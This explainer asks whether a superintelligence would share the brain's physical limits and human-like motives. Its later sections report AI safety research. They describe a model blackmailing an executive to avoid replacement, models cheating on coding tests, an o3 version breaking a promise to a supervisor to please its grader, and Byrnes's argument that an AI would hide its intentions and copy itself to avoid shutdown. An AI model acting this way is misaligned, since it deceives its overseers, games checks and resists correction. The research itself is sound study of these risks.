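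The brain's chemistry also affected the forecast less than the rate of progress did. If tracking chemicals at every synapse meant that training AGI took a hundred times more computing, the forecast date would be less than four years later at the growth rate Cotra expected, and about two years later at the actual rate.

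## Would a superintelligence share the brain's physical limits?

Two machines that do the same amount of computing can differ in how quickly they answer a question and whether they can be copied. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included these properties in a list of advantages he expected digital minds to have over biological ones, in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. The table gives some of his comparisons, along with the kind of resemblance to a brain that would give an AI the same limit.

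| Property | Brain | Digital machine | Resemblance that would impose the brain's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | About 200 signals a second at most | About 2 billion cycles a second | Material |
| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres a second | 300 million metres a second | Material |
| Largest size for a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet | Material |
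| Working memory | Four or five items | Potentially much larger | Architecture |
| Editing | Slow and difficult | Easy to change and test | Material |
| Copying | Children inherit none of their parents' memories | Exact copies on any spare hardware | Material or low-level mechanism |
| Sharing memories | Years of teaching | Swapping files | Internal representations that differ between individuals |

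Most of these limits come from living tissue, so an AI could have the brain's learning algorithm, or represent the world much as people do, without sharing them.

Signal speed limits the size of a brain. A nerve signal can travel at most 1.2 metres in 10 milliseconds, so if signals must cross the brain and return within that time, it can be no more than 0.6 metres wide. A brain of that width would still have about 80 times the volume of a human brain, so energy and childbirth probably limit the size of our brains more than signal speed does. Distance would also delay signals in a very large machine. Light would need about 0.13 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return, so a superintelligence spread over several continents would work better if each part could do a lot on its own.

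Bostrom's figure for long-term memory is more doubtful. He cites an estimate that an adult actually remembers about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone can store. But *More than MACs* estimates that the brain's synapses could hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 470,000 times as much.

### Why fast chips don't think ten million times faster

By Bostrom's figures, a chip's components are ten million times faster than neurons. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why the chip doesn't think ten million times faster. Nvidia's A100 chip ticks 1.4 billion times a second, but it needs about 30 ticks just to fetch a number from its nearest store. Multiplying two large tables of numbers efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large language model might have 100 layers, each with two multiplications that have to happen one after the other:

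100 × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

The model has to finish each token before it starts the next, so it can therefore write about 50 tokens a second, which takes about 10,000 sequential multiplications. Bostrom estimates that a brain can perform only about a hundred sequential steps a second. The two kinds of step aren't equivalent, but the comparison suggests that the model's speed advantage is closer to a hundredfold than ten-millionfold.

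Memory also slows the machine down. To produce a token for a single user, a chip has to read all the weights it will use, which gives a rough limit:

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to a phone that reads 77 gigabytes a second. A model with 8 billion weights at half a byte each takes up 4 gigabytes, so the phone can produce about 19 tokens a second.

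Dividing a model's weights among several chips speeds it up until the chips spend too long waiting for one another. Erdil (2025) calculates in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that Nvidia's H100 chips could run an 8-billion-weight model at up to 966 tokens a second, using 11 chips. The limit for GPT-4, based on an outside report of its design, was 56 tokens a second with 173 chips. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many weights takes about twice as long per token. Larger models therefore tend to be slower, for much the same reason that a larger brain would be.

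Engineers have reduced these delays by putting memory next to the processors, somewhat as a brain stores knowledge in the synapses it computes with. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on such chips, made by Cerebras, at up to 750 tokens a second, more than a hundred times as fast as normal speech. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) estimated that hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second per user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models or better algorithms.

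*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people handle only about 10 bits of useful information a second in tasks as different as typing and memorising. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* contrasts this with the billion or so bits a second that the senses take in. Many researchers dispute that the brain is so slow, partly because the estimate counts only information that affects the task.

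An AI could simulate the brain's slow chemical signals faster than they occur in the brain. Only a machine that used real molecules would be limited to their natural speed. If a chemical's level takes 69 seconds to halve in an animal, a computer that simulates the process in one-second steps, running 1,000 steps a second, would finish in about 0.07 seconds.

Some delays would affect any machine, however little it resembled a brain. Kelly points out that nobody can discover how cells age by thought alone. It requires experiments on cells, which can take months or years to produce results.

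### Knowledge that outlives its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton expects AI to overtake people mainly because digital systems are better at acquiring and sharing knowledge, not because their parts are faster. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises his contrast between two kinds of computer. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but the same program gives the same results on any of them. An analogue computer, which calculates with continuous physical quantities such as currents, could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own parts. But what it learned would work only on that machine and would be lost when the machine broke, so Hinton calls such computation "mortal". An old analogue machine could train a new one to imitate its outputs, but this is slow, as teaching is for humans.

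Copies of a digital network can also learn from different data and pool the results:

change to each weight = (change in copy 1 + … + change in copy n) ÷ n

Every copy of a digital model can benefit from what the others learned. Hinton said in a 2025 lecture, summarised in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, that this makes digital systems millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. As a rough illustration, a network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits. A person who could pass on 10 bits a second would need about 400 years to recite them, but a fast data-centre link can send them in a third of a second. This comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge, because many of the bits are redundant and a good student can learn a lot from one sentence.

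Averaging weights across copies works only if each weight does the same job in every copy. If two networks began with different random weights, the same unit might respond to faces in one and wheels in the other. Bostrom likewise expects that the first whole brain emulations could not swap memories directly. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and its copies then communicate mostly in text.

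### The price of brain-like hardware

An analogue chip can multiply using little more than Ohm's law:

current = voltage × conductance

If an analogue chip represents an input as a voltage and a weight as a conductance, the current is their product, and the chip can add several products by joining their wires. It doesn't have to fetch the weight from a separate memory, which saves energy. But *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) explains that no two analogue devices are exactly alike. If a conductance is 5% too high, so is the product, and such errors build up in a large circuit.

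Jin and Chaffey (2026) simulated a circuit of 13 artificial neurons that sorts flowers into three species by their measurements in *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*. They trained the network in software, then copied its weights into circuits with slightly mismatched transistors. The software version identified 90% of the test flowers correctly. With larger mismatches, the typical copy got 77% right and the worst only 53%. When the researchers let the four worst circuits continue learning on their own hardware, accuracy rose to between 88% and 96%. The circuits could learn to work around their faults, but each needed its own training.

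Hinton's trade-off isn't absolute. In *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (2022), researchers trained a network on a model of a very faulty optical chip, and the trained network transferred exactly to less faulty chips without retraining. But this method requires a good model of the faults, which Hinton's mortal computer is meant to do without.

Analogue hardware is also far from running the largest models. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), earlier tests used language models with only 1 to 3 billion weights. *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference* (2026) simulated a system that switches between analogue and digital as it runs. By one measure, this reduced the computing resources needed by 45%, but it made the model about 8% worse on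 a standard measure of how well it predicts text. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that backpropagation works poorly on analogue circuits because mismatched parts distort the gradients.

A machine can use less energy and still be easy to copy if it is less flexible. The start-up Taalas, which AMD (2026) has agreed to buy, built the HC1, a digital chip with one 8-billion-weight language model permanently wired into it. Taalas claims the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second using a tenth of the usual power, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The outlet got almost 16,000 when it tried the company's chatbot. A factory can make any number of these chips, but they can't run any other model, and users can make only small adjustments to this one.

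*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking this much further by building a trained network into the structure of a material, such as a block of patterned glass that light passes through. The researchers think such devices could hold 10¹⁵ weights or more, but their estimates are rough and they haven't built one yet. A superintelligence might learn on digital computers and use cheap, fixed hardware for work that rarely changes.

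### Ten thousand agents and one brain

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 agents, which were copies of a language model that could run code and send messages. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they worked. Staff had some groups try to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth and others try to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The agents found the solution 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a proof that a computer could check.

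The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, a normal speed for a large model. On average, each sent a message only once every 20 minutes, after writing about 48,000 tokens. Most of the work therefore happened within individual agents.

A brain can't work this way, because its regions exchange signals many times a second and none of them could do mathematical research alone. Each agent had all the model's knowledge. OpenAI could make the agents start from opposite assumptions, and it replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through. At a large scale, the system was organized less like a brain than like a research institute where everyone had the same education.

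People still provided some of the organisation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the method in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public price.

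OpenAI did not report how long a smaller group would have taken. Adding workers helps only with work they can do at the same time:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence and n is the number of workers. If s is 1%, 10,000 agents work only 99 times as fast as one. Using many agents is therefore a good way to try many possible proofs, but a single faster mind would be better for a long chain of reasoning. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's similar view that different forms of superintelligence suit different tasks, although any could eventually create the others.

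### Can one system be better at everything?

Kelly thinks complex AI on silicon will have minds unlike ours, and he doubts that any of them will surpass us at everything. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it isn't cleverer than us overall. He also applies an engineering rule to minds: "You can only have tradeoffs". He concludes that a general-purpose mind will perform worse than specialized minds at their specialties, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

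Kelly is right that designs involve trade-offs, but a system can be worse than specialized systems at every task and still be better than any human. A chess program on a phone is weaker than one on a supercomputer, yet both beat the world champion. Kelly would also have to show that the trade-offs keep machines below human level at something important. Humans face severe trade-offs too, since one small brain has to do everything on about 20 watts.

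A system can also avoid some trade-offs by switching between specialised parts. Many large language models use a "mixture of experts", in which only some groups of weights work on each token. Erdil gives the number of active weights in roughly this form:

active weights = shared weights + expert weights ÷ s

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number in use. With 40 billion shared weights, 960 billion expert weights and s = 32, the model uses only 70 billion of its trillion weights for each token. These experts don't usually correspond to subjects such as law or chess, but the design shows that a model can add specialised parts without doing much more arithmetic. The cost moves to memory instead. With 100 requests at once, the chips still have to read about 96% of the experts. The model also has to choose the right experts, and a poor choice could waste the ability it has.

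A larger system can combine different programs, as OpenAI did when it used agents, Codex and proof-checking software together. Bostrom expects digital minds to gain new modules for subjects such as engineering, much as our brains have specialised machinery for vision. Kelly accepts that "societies of mind" could exceed us in many ways, but insists that "no one entity will do all we do better". Whether a collection of programs counts as one entity is partly a matter of definition, and it will hardly matter to users and competitors if the collection hands every task to a part that does it better than people. Kelly may still be right that people will remain better at some things, but a superintelligence only has to exceed us at nearly all intellectual tasks.

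### Speed, copying, energy and prediction in four cases

The table applies these points to four ways an advanced AI could resemble or differ from a brain. The last column shows how well people could predict the system's abilities and mistakes from what they know about brains. It does not cover motives. The energy entries are the least certain because they depend heavily on how much biological detail a machine needs and how many users share it.

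| Case | Speed | Copying | Energy use | Ease of human prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living tissue required | Similar to ours for each brain; more brains could work in parallel | Very difficult; each brain has to grow and learn | Low, about 20 watts for tissue equivalent to one brain | Highest, though less reliable for tissue that is much larger or wired differently |
| Brain-like algorithm on chips | Depends on the chips; could be much faster than ours | Exact on digital chips, often imperfect on analogue ones | Uncertain; analogue chips might need much less than digital ones | Moderate; research on how brains learn would help |
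| Similar representations only | Already over 100 times as fast as speech for some large language models | Exact on digital chips | Can be low per word with many users, but high for training | Limited; people could predict which things it treats as alike, but not how it solves problems |
| Little resemblance | Depends on the hardware, the algorithm and any experiments it needs | Exact if digital | Unknown; the brain is a poor guide | Lowest; people would have to test the system itself |

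## Would a superintelligence have human-like motives and emotions?

When someone hasn't eaten enough, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes them feel hungry. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes describes how it also makes food more rewarding, slows growth, lowers fertility and dulls pain. Fear releases hormones that speed up the heart. Attachment also involves chemicals such as vasopressin, which influences how voles mate.

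A computer can prove theorems without any of these chemicals, so we can infer little from its ability about what, if anything, it will want. Human-like motives may still be possible without the chemicals, because a program can store a number for thirst and use it to make water more rewarding. A superintelligence's motives would therefore depend on what developers build into it and what it picks up in training.

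### Byrnes's two subsystems

To explain where human motives come from, Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that doesn't. The first, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are random and useless, but they gradually improve with experience.

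The other part, the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its rules come from the genes. Byrnes compares them to the tedious parts of tax software, such as a rule that attaches a particular form if the taxpayer lives in California. A rule in the brain might be to get goosebumps when cold, or to treat the edge of a cliff as bad.

The Steering Subsystem needs its own senses to apply these rules. For instance, a mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, because it may be a bird of prey. Learning this by trial and error would be dangerous for a young mouse. The visual cortex might learn to recognise such shapes, but the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect those neurons to the circuit for running away. The mouse instead relies on a separate visual system in the brainstem, which the genes can wire up directly.

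Other signals from the Steering Subsystem train the Learning Subsystem. The most important is reward, and dopamine seems to carry the errors in the brain's predictions of it. Humans and squirrels have similar learning machinery, but in Byrnes's simplified example, the human brainstem rewards social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts, so they learn very different skills. Similarly, the same AI program can learn chess or Go, depending on what its developers reward.

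Byrnes concludes that every human motive, including the desire for justice, ultimately comes from the Steering Subsystem. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he points out that MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and friendly contact as well as aggression. But MuZero is only one kind of program, and rodent parenting is very different from a human sense of justice, so this evidence doesn't establish that every human motive comes from the Steering Subsystem.

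### Connecting instincts to ideas

Byrnes also has to explain how fixed rules can respond to ideas that didn't exist when the rules evolved. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, but his Steering Subsystem has no concept of a scientist.

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for crying, using the current activity of the Learning Subsystem. A simple learning rule could do this:

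change in connection = learning rate × (actual signal − predicted signal) × activity of the sending neuron

Laughter shows how this might work. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger in an otherwise safe situation, as when a parent tickles the baby. Neurons that are active at such moments then develop stronger connections to the Thought Assessor for laughter. As the child grows, the assessor learns to recognise more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, until a joke can set off the same response as tickling.

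Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but thinks several findings support it. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if these regions contain many special-purpose rules. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. When a young songbird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the song it is copying. When it sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals.

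These findings are good evidence that brains have many specialised training signals, and that some depend on the animal's own memories. They don't show that Thought Assessors exist. The variety of cells in the hypothalamus could also reflect its many jobs in running the body. Marblestone expects that testing the theory properly would require very large brain-mapping projects.

He nevertheless thinks AI researchers could learn from this part of neuroscience. In his view, they have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules, but have barely explored which training signals to use.

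### Objections to dividing the brain in two

Byrnes's division resembles the "triune brain", a popular theory from the 1960s and 1970s that the brain evolved in three layers, beginning with a "lizard brain" and ending with the neocortex. Neuroscientists have rejected the theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers.

Byrnes agrees that the triune theory is wrong, but his own theory doesn't require one subsystem to be older than the other. He thinks that both existed half a billion years ago and that their proportions have changed since. The telencephalon, which belongs mostly to the Learning Subsystem, makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 45% of a crocodile's and 22% of a frog's.

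Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, disagree with Byrnes on a more basic point. They think the cortex contains innate modules for particular tasks and doesn't learn from scratch. Other researchers think evolution has in effect pretrained it. If either group is right, some social motives could be built into the cortex itself, and engineers who copied its design might copy those motives too. The exact boundary between the subsystems therefore matters less for AI than whether intelligence can work without social motives.

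### Capable and callous

Byrnes sorts innate drives into those that general intelligence needs, other drives that people have, and drives that no animal has. The first group probably includes curiosity, and perhaps an urge to pay attention to people and language, because a program with only curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever. These drives may be necessary only early in training. An experienced AI that wanted to invent a better solar cell would look for new information anyway, because it would have learned that information is useful.

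Byrnes puts love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness in the second group. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science, carry out elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about ethics without caring about ethics. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman without an amygdala who largely lacks negative social emotions. All have general intelligence, though their social drives differ greatly. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes infers that an AI with the brain's learning method but the wrong innate drives could be highly capable and "callously indifferent to human welfare".

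Sociopaths are an imperfect test of this. Byrnes accepts that they have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. They also grow up among other people. Their example shows that someone can be intelligent without compassion, but not that intelligence can develop without any interest in others. It still supports Byrnes's warning, because an AI that is interested in people but has no compassion for them could be very dangerous.

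He expects developers to build such an AI by default. They need only the first group of drives to get a working system, and it is easy to add a drive from the third, such as increasing a company's bank balance. This would work well at first, but a more capable AI might discover that it could increase the balance faster by hacking the bank.

Developers normally deal with such surprises by turning the program off, changing its reward and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will eventually fail, because an AI that plans well enough will see being switched off as an obstacle to its goal. It might hide its intentions and copy itself elsewhere before anyone notices a problem.

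### Emotions learned from text

Language models have no hypothalamus, but they have another source of human likeness in the enormous amount of human writing they learn from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the AI assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

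An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model needs some grasp of anger to predict what either will write next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this grasp inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the name of the emotion. They then recorded its activations on the stories and calculated

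emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average activation for all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors respond to the meaning of a passage as well as its wording. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user claimed to feel great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, than when the amount was 1,000, although the two messages differed by only one digit.

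To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations as it worked:

new activation = old activation + s × typical size of an activation × emotion's direction

The number s sets the strength of the change, and a negative value suppresses the emotion. The researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, this would raise the chance of the model choosing it over an equally rated activity from 50% to 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

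Two other tests gave the model a reason to misbehave. In one, it played a company's AI assistant that discovered it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the other, it had to write code that added up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could. The table shows how often the model blackmailed or cheated when s was 0.05 or −0.05.

| Change to the model | Blackmail | Cheating on the code |
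|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The extra desperation didn't always show in the model's writing. In one coding transcript, its reasoning stayed composed while it worked out how to cheat, so a reader would have had no warning. Reduced calm was easier to spot, because the model wrote in capitals and interrupted itself.

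Positive emotions also didn't always lead to better behaviour. Happiness and sadness both made blackmail less common. Strong anger made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Making the model more loving or calm made it agree too readily with users. With the "loving" vector, for example, it encouraged someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Suppressing love or calm made it harsh.

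The blackmail test used an early version of the model. The released version recognised the scenario as a test too often, so the percentages don't show how often it would blackmail anyone in real use. They do show that the model's concepts of emotion help cause its behaviour. This makes the model different from Byrnes's sociopath, who can define compassion but isn't moved by it. But the model learned about desperation as well as compassion, and either concept can affect what it does.

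### What the emotion vectors do not show

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, and their experiments can't settle whether it is conscious. They also found clear differences from human emotion. The model uses the same vectors for its own character, the user and people in stories, whereas a person normally experiences only their own emotions firsthand.

The vectors also track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, partly because neuromodulators and looping brain activity maintain the mood. The researchers found no such lasting state in the model. It may not need one, because it can use attention to look back at the bad news when it's relevant. They couldn't rule out a lasting state that their method misses.

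The vectors seem to come mostly from the original training on text, since they also work in the model before developers turn it into an assistant. Later training changes how active they are. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more "brooding" and "gloomy" and less "playful" and "enthusiastic", perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model not to flatter users or be hostile.

### Siding with the grader

Developers also train models with rewards, and an automatic grader often decides which answers earn them. This could teach a model to care about the grader's judgement instead of what its users or developers want. These two motives are hard to tell apart, because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

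Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one option, A, while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, B. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

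grader's influence = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

They applied this to versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from four stages of a training run that included no safety training. Many tests involved harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

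In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of what the model had learned about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

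The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, so learning this didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did make it keep its word. If it is honest only because it expects a reward, it may stop being honest when it thinks nobody is checking.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The grader's influence on a choice of coding style had risen from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

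The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run and mostly short coding tasks. When the researchers tried the method on a model they had trained to please users, the model still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They think the training hadn't worked well enough. The method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

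### Could the goals be alien?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training is likely to produce goals quite unlike those its developers intended. They compare it to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet food. People then invented sweeteners with no calories. Training likewise rewards an AI for its behaviour, and many different goals could lead to the right behaviour during training. Once the AI had more power, it might pursue its goals in ways nobody had expected or wanted.

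The o3 experiments support part of this argument, because training seems to have given the model an aim that its developers didn't intend. But wanting a good mark is a familiar human motive, and the emotion vectors show that a model trained on human writing can also behave in recognisably human ways. The argument is more worrying for a system that learns mainly from rewards and its own experience.

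Byrnes similarly distinguishes language models from the brain-like AGI that he predicts will overtake them. He thinks language models follow instructions fairly sensibly because they learned to imitate people, and he doesn't expect that to help with brain-like AGI.

### Building in social drives

Byrnes describes two paths to safety in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*. One is "social-instinct AGI", an AI with something like human social drives. The other is to choose an AI's goals directly and control them closely. His basic case for social-instinct AGI, given in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, is that if people can bring about a good future, then AIs similar enough to people probably can too, and if people can't, the situation is hopeless anyway.

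*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* outlines his plan to find the fairly simple rules that innate circuits follow and work out how they lead to moral behaviour. Geoffrey Hinton has made a related suggestion based on maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a much more intelligent and powerful adult. Marblestone thinks this could become a real research programme. Researchers might, for example, compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

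The proposal assumes that a few innate circuits produce most of our concern for others, and that they would have the same effect in a machine. If Pinker is right about innate modules, a copy of the hypothalamus's rules might leave out much of what makes people kind. Byrnes also rejects the idea that raising an AI in a loving family would be enough. Children respond to love partly because of innate drives, and many adopt different habits once they leave home. An AI that keeps learning would likewise spend most of its life outside its developers' control.

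Even an accurate copy of human social drives could be dangerous. These drives include jealousy and the desire for status, and people with normal instincts have started wars. A mother is devoted mainly to her own child, so an AI with a similar attachment to one company might treat everyone else badly. Nobody has observed these instincts in a mind far more powerful than everyone around it, and Marblestone warns that a method that works for the human brain might not work for a superintelligence.

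### Leaving drives out

Jeff Hawkins, whose work on the cortex influenced Byrnes, thinks engineers can avoid the problem by copying only the part of the brain that learns. In Byrnes's summary, Hawkins argues that the cortex has no more goals of its own than a map does, and that greed and self-preservation come from older parts of the brain.

Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but he points out that nobody plans to build only a cortex. A useful AI has to do something, so its developers will have to give it goals. It may also need a drive like curiosity to learn much.

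A less extreme version of the proposal would allow an AI to have preferences about how it acts, but not about the world far in the future. Such an AI would have little reason to gather resources or resist being switched off, since the benefits of both come later. Byrnes expects it would achieve too little to compete with a rival company's less cautious AI. However, he notes that people have both kinds of preference and still built science and a global economy, so a powerful AI might not need to care only about the future.

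Hawkins's proposal also does not account for the human motives in training data. A language model with no drive to survive can still learn how a desperate character behaves, and this learning may be enough for it to threaten someone when it plays an AI facing replacement. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest choosing training texts in which characters cope well with setbacks, and monitoring models for signs of desperation. They warn against simply penalising a model for expressing negative emotions, because it might learn to hide them.
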